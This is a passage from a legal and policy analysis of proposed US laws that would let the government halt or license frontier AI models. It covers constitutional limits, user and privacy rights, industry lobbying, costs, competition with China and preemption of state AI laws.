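*Freedman* may not apply, however. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system whose criteria have nothing to do with content doesn't need *Freedman*'s safeguards, only clear standards and ordinary court review. A licence that depended on how well a company guarded its weights would fit *Thomas*, but one that depended on whether the model's answers were acceptable would not. Cato proposed a similar distinction in its review of the June draft, asking for content-neutral standards with exceptions only for listed catastrophic harms.

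Even the *Bernstein* panel objected largely to how the encryption licences worked. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, the president faced no deadline once a case reached him, and applicants had no meaningful access to a court. Congress could avoid all three defects. Mark and Scher likewise expect a well-designed approval system to survive a First Amendment challenge, but they think a law classifying AI research as secret would face a much harder test.

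The Supreme Court's most relevant recent decision favours the government. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court unanimously upheld a law that would close an app with about 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but reviewed the law fairly leniently, because Congress had acted to keep personal data from China. A single official who suspended a model overnight would have a weaker case for lenient review, because TikTok could continue under a new owner, and Congress had debated the danger and passed a law naming the company.

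### Orders before hearings

Due process normally requires a hearing before the government closes a business, but courts have long made an exception for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let food inspectors seize chicken they believed was rotten and hear the owner's objections later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law letting inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, partly because the government had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days. The lack of warning is therefore not a fatal defect in either emergency bill. The harder question is what recourse the company has immediately after the order.

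| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Kill Switch Act, draft of 13 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the order | Required, unless the danger leaves no time | Not required |
| Review inside the agency | Hearing and decision within 30 days of an application | Reconsideration within five days; silence counts as refusal |
| Evidence the company receives | All the information the Secretary relied on | No stated right to any |
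| Does asking for review suspend the order? | No | No |
| Earliest ordinary court review | After a final order | Immediately |

The July FRONTIER Act offers a better hearing than the Kill Switch draft, but the draft provides a quicker route to a judge. Under either proposal, the delay inside the agency does not look unconstitutional by itself. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a rule under which a suspended bank official might wait 90 days for a decision.

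Keeping an order in force during an appeal is also defensible, since otherwise a company could switch a dangerous model back on just by appealing. It becomes unfair if no one independent reviews the order for weeks, or if the company doesn't know what it has to rebut. Anthropic had the second problem in June. According to its statement, reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

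Under the Kill Switch draft, a company could reach the D.C. Circuit knowing little about the evidence against it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), that court ruled that a Chinese-owned company ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Judges would probably apply *Ralls* to an AI developer, but Congress could settle the question sooner by writing the right into the bill.

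A less obvious gap in the July FRONTIER Act is that its early route to court for constitutional claims covers only challenges to section 8 or to the Secretary's structure or authority. Suppose a developer accepts that section 8 is valid but argues that the Secretary used it to punish the company for criticizing the president, as Anthropic successfully argued about the Pentagon before Judge Lin. The Secretary would say this claim has to wait because it challenges one order, not the section. The developer could reply that no official has authority to retaliate against speech, so the claim does challenge the Secretary's authority. The U.S. House of Representatives text should settle this by extending the exception to claims about a particular order. The Supreme Court said in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury, which makes a 45-day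 wait hard to justify for such claims.

Due process would protect a first-time licence applicant less than a company that already has a model on sale. The company has an existing business to lose, while the applicant mostly has a hope of permission, and the Supreme Court held in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that hoping for a benefit does not create a property interest in it. Mark and Scher think the due-process risk of a licensing law is small, but they advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

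### Users who lose access

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the June letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and that every customer had lost both models by that night. Those customers had rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The ruling rested on the readers' rights and didn't depend on whether the foreign authors had any.

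A user's lawsuit matters most when the developer would rather stay on good terms with the government than fight it. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, argued among other things that the models and their output were informational materials, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Under section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act, only the developer could request a hearing or apply to have an order lifted, and the ban on early court review would apply to users too. Congress could at least let affected customers submit evidence, especially about harm the Secretary may not know of.

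Section 8 also lacks the Kill Switch draft's requirement to tell users about an order and how it might affect them. Neither bill would give users time to retrieve their work, though an order could usually allow this while still shutting off the dangerous function.

How much users lose depends on the alternatives available. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, so nobody lost access to information as a reader of a banned book does. EFF replied that the export controls kept security teams from using the best models to find flaws before attackers with nearly equal tools could exploit them. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), from a group of security researchers, described an open letter that asked for a more transparent process, while accepting that governments may regulate AI companies. This criticism is more about a poorly targeted order than about censorship,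 and a narrower order would have addressed much of it.

### Inspectors, weights and private conversations

The government needs access to a model to judge it, and that access can put the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong at risk. The 13 July Kill Switch draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would require a company under an order to preserve its telemetry. A chatbot's records can include what users told it about their health, legal problems or employers. The draft sets no limit on how long the company must keep these records and no restriction on investigators reading conversations unrelated to the incident. Courts have often held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they hand to a company, although *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for cellphone location history.

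The company has some protection of its own. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to get a neutral ruling before complying. A company could seek such a ruling before complying with a subpoena under the Kill Switch draft. But the draft also allows on-site inspections to check that a company has obeyed an order, and it doesn't mention a warrant. The Court has allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, including mining and gun dealing, and the government might claim that AI has become another. Congress could avoid that dispute by requiring a warrant except in an emergency. It could also protect users by requiring inspectors to remove names and delete whatever they don't need.

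Giving an agency access to model weights raises a different concern, because an agency that holds a copy for testing can also run the model, perhaps for purposes the developer has refused to support. This concern is plausible, since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began partly over mass surveillance. S. 2938, as introduced in 2025, would let the Energy Department demand the weights of any covered system. Legislators could easily write a clause that limits use of the weights to testing and penalizes other uses, but outsiders would struggle to check compliance inside a classified laboratory.

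Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, sees inspection itself as a step towards censorship. Her office's *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* objects that AI companies have let the government inspect models before release. Inspectors looking for pathogen instructions don't need to record a model's political opinions, and a law could limit them to the dangers it lists, though it couldn't stop them from noticing those opinions.

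### Orders the public cannot read

The July FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, so a model could be unavailable for 45 days and return without any official explanation. The Secretary could redact a final order to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but would have to describe the kind of material removed and justify removing it. Section 8 doesn't forbid the developer to speak, so a company could announce an order itself, as Anthropic did in June. However, a company negotiating for its model's return might prefer to keep quiet.

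The Kill Switch draft doesn't require the government to publish orders. Its requirement to notify users would in practice make most orders public, but a shutdown of a model used only inside a company might stay secret. Nonpublic information that companies submit would also be exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. That exemption would not cover the order itself, so a journalist could still request the order, although the government might have other grounds for refusing.

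Much of this secrecy is justified because a full explanation could spread the knowledge that the order was meant to restrict. That justification weakens once the developer has fixed the flaw, and it never applied to facts such as the date of the order or the name of the model. Congress could require the Secretary to publish those facts within a few days and the full reasons for the order later.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check the reports behind an order. The July bill exempts the verifiers' assessments from freedom-of-information requests and requires the largest developers to publish redacted copies. If a redaction looks excessive, only the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can request a review, and the Under Secretary conducts it. A simple improvement would be to let a judge review the redactions, as judges already do in ordinary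 freedom-of-information cases.

### Pressure without an order

An official with the power to suspend a model could use the threat of suspension to influence what the model says. Suppose the Commerce Secretary's staff mention to a developer that its chatbot is unfair to the administration while they are deciding whether its safeguards are adequate. The developer may change the chatbot's answers, and there would be no order to challenge. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that a regulator may not coerce companies into suppressing speech, but enforcing that rule requires someone to discover the pressure and prove it.

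Free-speech groups have focused on this problem, which they call jawboning. FIRE has drafted a bill that would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. The JAWBONE Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced in June 2026, would allow lawsuits against officials who coerce AI providers over lawful speech and would make such contacts public, according to McKinney's *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure* (EFF, 2026). Rep. Harriet Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act would also allow lawsuits, including against officials who merely encourage a company to change a model's weights or answers because of a viewpoint, according to her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*.

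Either approach would work well alongside a power to halt training or deployment, because regulators and developers would need to talk constantly about safeguards. A public log of those talks, with dangerous details removed, would make it riskier for regulators to slip in a political request.

### Objections to the power itself

Faster court review, fuller reasons for agency orders and limits on inspectors would not satisfy every critic. FIRE prefers to rely on existing law, so it would probably oppose a licensing requirement even if the procedure were fair. It has also objected to laws that push developers to restrict model capabilities or deny people information, as a safety order on weapons advice would. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* (2026) allows only narrow room for regulating output. Its examples of unconstitutional proposals are bans on AI companions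 for minors and on AI expert advice, so TechFreedom may view an order against a hacking model differently.

The disagreement is mainly about whether the law can wait to act until after harm occurs. Under American free-speech law, courts generally punish a libel rather than ban the newspaper, because they can compensate the victim and the public can still read the paper. That approach makes sense for most of what a chatbot writes, but much less sense when the danger is a pathogen, because no payment would undo an epidemic.

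The conflict is hardest to avoid with open-weight models. Publishing weights resembles publishing a book more than any other use of a model does, and EFF has opposed restrictions on publishing unclassified software since the 1990s. But publishing weights is also the one act that no later order can reverse. A redrafted bill could have a judge decide within days whether particular weights pose the kind of immediate and irreparable danger that could justify a prior restraint under *Near*, with the government carrying the burden of proof. Anyone who thinks publication should never need permission would still object, and a regulator would object that the evidence might not be ready in time.

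## Industry objections and the demand to displace state law

By December 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for shared limits on their own work, while investors and trade groups were still objecting to much weaker rules. Many firms have also made ending state AI laws a condition of accepting any federal ones. Federal AI bills have probably lost as much support over that demand as over the idea of halting a model.

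### What OpenAI has asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that an agency license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. At another hearing two years later, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked him how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and offered in return to work voluntarily with federal testers.

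The company partly returned to its earlier position in June 2026, when it proposed mandatory government tests but gave the testers no power to block a release. In September Altman welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 30 November he and Greg Brockman went further in a memo. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) summarises it as a call for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each lab proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold.

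If a government official judges that proof, the lab is in much the same position as a licence applicant, but if the labs judge one another, nobody outside the industry can stop them.

OpenAI's requests have roughly followed the politics. Senators of both parties liked licensing in 2023, and the Senate majority wanted fewer rules in 2025. AI models also changed enormously over those years, so OpenAI's reversals don't prove bad faith. But a senator who wants the company's support for a halting power in 2027 would be wise to ask about specific bill text.

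### Anthropic and the rest of the industry

Anthropic has moved towards stricter rules. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the company at first asked only for transparency, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and early rules might have produced useless paperwork. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear, and he proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The government could block or reverse a release over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described his ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

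In May 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed licensing both the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Google disagreed a few weeks later, telling the Commerce Department that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields. In 2025 Google asked the White House to support preempting state laws on frontier models.

Meta has mostly resisted duties on developers, especially on those who publish model weights. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, but Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's own AI law.

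The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, has been the most consistent opponent of licensing. Marc Andreessen argued in a June 2023 essay that big AI companies were seeking a government-protected cartel. The firm wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI but not to regulate its development.

Trade groups have to satisfy members who disagree with each other. In October 2024, the Information Technology Industry Council and the advocacy group ARI asked Congress to make the government's AI Safety Institute permanent. That request was easy to agree on because the institute's tests were voluntary. NetChoice attacked even the audits in the June 2026 draft.

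In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026. About a year after paying to defeat supporters of regulation, Brockman co-wrote a memo asking for shared limits.

### The appeals of September and November 2026

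On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis had endorsed its direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

They had not endorsed a power to halt models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It calls for outside evaluators stationed inside each company, common limits agreed among labs in democratic countries, and eventually a deal with authoritarian governments. It asks governments to require the evaluators and says that some of the coordination would need their legal help. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

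His second essay, on 30 November, came closer to the bills. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases, and having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He would probably accept much of the SAFE AI Act draft and reject the pause that Sanders and Casar proposed.

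Other executives committed themselves to less. That day, Hassabis backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation", a statement compatible with supporting almost any bill.

In September, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for a law. Anthropic has since slowed down a little, delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and adopting a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve its successor, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. This could mean that the company isn't serious, or that it would fall too far behind if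 it waited three months and its rivals didn't, which is the usual argument for a law.

### Delay and cost

Some of the cost of a halt is easy to bound. If an order stopped every sale by a company with $5 billion in annual revenue for 45 days, the company would lose about

$5 billion × 45/365 ≈ $620 million

plus the business of customers who never came back. The loss would usually be smaller, since a developer could go on selling its older models, as Anthropic did in June.

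The harm to everyone else is harder to estimate, and the best evidence comes from medicine. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after Congress tightened drug approval in 1962. Britain also got fewer new drugs in those years, though it had changed its rules less, so some of the fall had other causes. Patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug did not appear in any accident report, and neither would people who could have used a delayed AI model. This is a good reason to put a deadline on a licensing agency, but a weaker objection to emergency orders, which would delay only the models that an official had found dangerous.

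The complaints about paperwork are less well supported. In a statement carried by Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Patrick Hedger of NetChoice said the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk, but he gave no example. The draft let developers impose security and confidentiality rules on auditors, and it exempted the audit reports from freedom-of-information requests. A leak would still be possible, but Hedger's objection doesn't address those protections.

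Large developers also do some of this work already. Parts of the draft's transparency section copied California's law almost word for word, as Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI.

### Ground lost to China

The tech industry has long argued that AI rules slow American companies and let Chinese ones catch up. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported this as a main argument against state laws, and Cruz has used it to argue for freeing AI from regulation, according to Fox News. Neither account includes an estimate of how long a given rule would delay American companies.

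Estimates of the American lead disagree. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 suggested a closer race, with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March on a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Such votes are a poor measure of the abilities that matter most here, since few people can tell which of two models is better at finding software flaws. Both figures leave out unreleased models, and VandeHei and Allen recount that by late November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their strongest internal models were too dangerous to release.

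With the US about seven months ahead of China, a single 45-day order against one company would do little harm. The other American labs would carry on, and the suspended company could usually keep working on different models. An order that blocks only a release doesn't reduce what the country's best model can do. It may slow Chinese labs slightly, because they can't train on the outputs of a model that nobody outside the company can use.

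A delay that recurs with every model is more serious. Let *L* be the lead in months, *g* the months that American labs take between generations of models, and *w* the months that a law adds each time. If Chinese labs keep the pace that American labs had before the law, the lead disappears after

*L* × (*g* + *w*) / *w*

months. With a lead of seven months, six months between generations and a three-month wait, that is 21 months. With a two-month wait it is 28. The true figure would probably be higher, because American labs could do useful work during the wait, and Chinese labs learn a good deal from American models and would lose some of that help. But the calculation shows that the China objection is fairly strong against a slow licensing system, and stronger still against an open-ended pause.

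Amodei accepts the point, and Berkowitz quotes his warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Beyond that, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. Supporters of stricter rules can also argue that being first does not help a country that loses control of its own model.

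### Rules that protect the leaders

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. He argued that, unlike large labs, businesses that build many small custom models cannot afford the fixed costs of compliance.

Fixed costs do favour large firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a 2022 study by Janssen and colleagues, found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. But that law applied to companies of every size, whereas Anthropic's June proposal would exempt smaller companies, and most of the bills have a computing threshold that a small custom model would never reach.

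Sacks's objection does apply to S. 2938, the testing bill. A small firm that adapted a large open-weight model could have to give the Energy Department the same materials as the company that built the model. Congress could fix this by exempting small firms, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards.

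The companies just behind the leaders probably have the most to fear from regulatory capture. A challenger with one product could fail during a suspension that would barely affect Google, and a rule that slowed everyone equally would help whoever was ahead when it took effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei's second essay. Investors may have expected the limits to hurt rivals more, or may have doubted that Congress would pass them.

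Airlines have had both an economic regulator and a safety regulator. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start new scheduled airlines and granted none. Congress ended the board's control over routes in 1978, and many new airlines started up, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to certify that each one was safe. Unlike the FAA, the board could refuse an airline because the market already had enough of them. An AI regulator would be much harder to capture if the law barred it from considering competition.

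### Open-weight models

Publishers of open weights object that a power to halt training or deployment would hurt them most, because a cautious official would tend to refuse permission for an irreversible release. Meta made a related argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024, saying that developers would stop publishing models if the law held them responsible for how other people used the models.

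Open models bring benefits. Hugging Face's investigators needed one to analyse the break-in on their servers, and start-ups use them to avoid paying a larger competitor for every request. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reviewed the evidence and advised against restricting open weights for the time being, but recommended that the government keep watching for new dangers.

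No American law has ever required permission to publish a model's weights, so any estimate of how many developers such a law would drive away is a guess. The number should be small if the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, since most people who publish models work on far smaller ones.

The better objection is that American law can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing an equally capable model. If one already has, blocking the American model prevents little and sends users to the Chinese one. Otherwise, blocking it may give defenders several months to fix software flaws or stockpile medicines. An agency should therefore have to consider which models people can already download before it forbids publication, and to reconsider when that changes.

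### Whether the government is competent

Anthropic used to make a version of this objection. In his June essay, Amodei cited the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and said this was why the company had asked for so little in 2023 and 2024.

J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the June draft was "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

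To help CAISI recruit technical experts, the draft would have let the Commerce Secretary hire them outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000 a year. That is generous for a government job, but leading AI labs pay their senior researchers far more. The section creating the new centre would also have expired after three years, which would have made leaving a career in industry less attractive.

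Bullock treats the government's weakness as a reason to start sooner. If AI becomes very dangerous within a few years, he argues, the federal government will have to step in whether or not it is ready, and it can't build the necessary expertise in a few months. This is a convincing case for hiring testers and inspectors now, but not for giving an agency its full powers on the first day. Congress could let each power take effect only once the staff to use it are in place.

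### What the industry wanted in return

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Companies want it because a model sold nationwide could otherwise face 50 sets of rules, and the strictest state would in effect set the rules for the whole country. For frontier models, this is mostly a worry about the future so far, because California, New York and Illinois have passed the main state laws, and Bullock describes their transparency rules as substantially identical.

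In 2025 the industry sought preemption of state AI laws while offering very little in return. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that tech companies wanted a single light-touch federal law to displace dozens of state ones. That May the House passed a ten-year ban on state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, with exceptions for general laws and for laws that promote AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The measure contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

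Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that a later five-year version of the ban would have blocked, from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, tech companies and Sacks tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

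The White House has also opposed individual state bills. In early 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required tech companies to explain how they protect consumers. Fiefia told Michigan Public that the administration sent a one-line memo calling the bill unfixable, and that it never came to a vote (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). State lawmakers object that Washington is telling them to stop even though Congress has passed almost nothing itself.

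After two defeats, supporters of preemption had to offer something in exchange. Obernolte, who had backed the 2025 ban, spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to Bullock. Trahan eventually agreed, partly because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to computer systems.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Their discussion draft, released on 4 June 2026, would limit state law for three years in exchange for federal audit requirements. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a licensed auditor to check its work twice a year. Smaller frontier developers, with revenue above $50 million, would have to publish a report on each new model and tell CAISI about serious incidents within 15 days. Violations of the main duties could cost up to $1 million a day.

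The draft's rules for frontier developers gave no official the power to halt a model. That power came seven weeks later, with the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, a court could have stopped a release indirectly. A large developer had to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General could ask a judge to enforce that duty, so a judge could have held a company to a promise not to release a certain kind of model. But the company could have rewritten the framework first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

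An auditor's warning would have had little more force because, as Bullock explains, the draft clearly penalised a developer for failing to hire an auditor or refusing access to its records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. Another clause Obernolte and Trahan included would have barred any government from regulating an activity using information about it that a company had shared with CAISI under CAISI's general duties. Such a clause makes companies more willing to share information, but if it applied to a test that revealed a serious danger, it could also have stopped officials from acting on the result.

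In return, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws and rules about what happens after release.

The two halves of the bargain would not have started together. Suppose the draft had become law on 1 March 2027:

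| Date | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | State laws on model development lose their force |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have a federal framework and an auditor |
| 1 March 2030 | The federal duties and the limit on state law both expire |

States would have given up three years of authority for about two years of federal frameworks and audits. The model reports would have begun immediately, and incident reporting within about six months. Congress could have avoided this gap by displacing each state rule only when its federal replacement took effect.

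### The dispute over which state laws would fall

DLA Piper and Bullock thought the draft could displace the frontier model laws of Illinois, California and New York. They are probably right, since all three laws regulate how a developer manages risk before it releases a model. The Washington Examiner, however, wrote that the draft would not override the Illinois law.

Bullock expected courts to go further and look at what a state law does, regardless of its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted California's ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may regulate. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots for children might be preempted if a company could obey it only by training the model differently.

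He called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but still thought it would do more harm than good as written. He was most troubled that it would block laws states had not yet passed. As the dangers grew, states would probably want stricter rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the draft would have prevented them from acting.

Others objected to the bargain itself. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called it a giveaway to the industry. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", and House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the auditors but wanted states to keep the lead. The draft also let state attorneys general sue developers,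 but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would have paused theirs.

### Why the later bills leave stricter state laws alone

| Text | State laws it would displace | Federal power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Reports, audits and fines |
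| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act, around the start of December 2026 | None that are stronger | Licences in the MONITOR Act; power to block dangerous models in the revised FRONTIER Act |

As the proposed federal powers grew, the bills limited state law less. If the bills were simply a trade between regulators and industry, stronger federal powers should have come with more preemption.

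This is partly due to the elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Many Democrats opposed the June draft because of its effect on state law, so a Democratic sponsor who includes preemption now loses allies before securing any Republican votes.

There are also good substantive reasons to keep state laws. A new federal regulator will need a year or two to hire staff and write rules, and state laws can cover that period. They would also still apply if a later president told the regulator to do nothing. State and federal rules can coexist fairly easily when the state requires reports and the federal regulator can issue emergency orders, since a company can comply with both.

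Federal and state rules fit together less well under a licensing law. If the MONITOR Act's regulator approved a model and California then banned it, the federal approval would be useless to the developer in its home state. The industry's complaint about 50 sets of rules is strongest in this case, because a company that might have accepted a federal licence in exchange for certainty has little reason to support one that doesn't provide it.

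Leaving state laws in place has already made it harder to win Republican votes. Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revision, and President Trump is unlikely to sign a bill that protects state AI laws, since he has ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

Bullock suggested a narrower trade, in which Congress would displace only the state laws on catastrophic risk that the federal system replaces. He expected most AI safety groups, and others such as child-safety advocates, to support or at least tolerate that.

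An AI law could displace state safety rules only for models that the federal regulator had examined in depth. Courts have drawn a similar distinction for medical devices. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let patients bring state-law claims over a pacemaker that had reached the market through a quick federal review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked similar claims over a catheter that had passed the FDA's full approval process. Under such an AI law, developers would have a reason to seek the in-depth examination, and states could still regulate every model that had not been through it.
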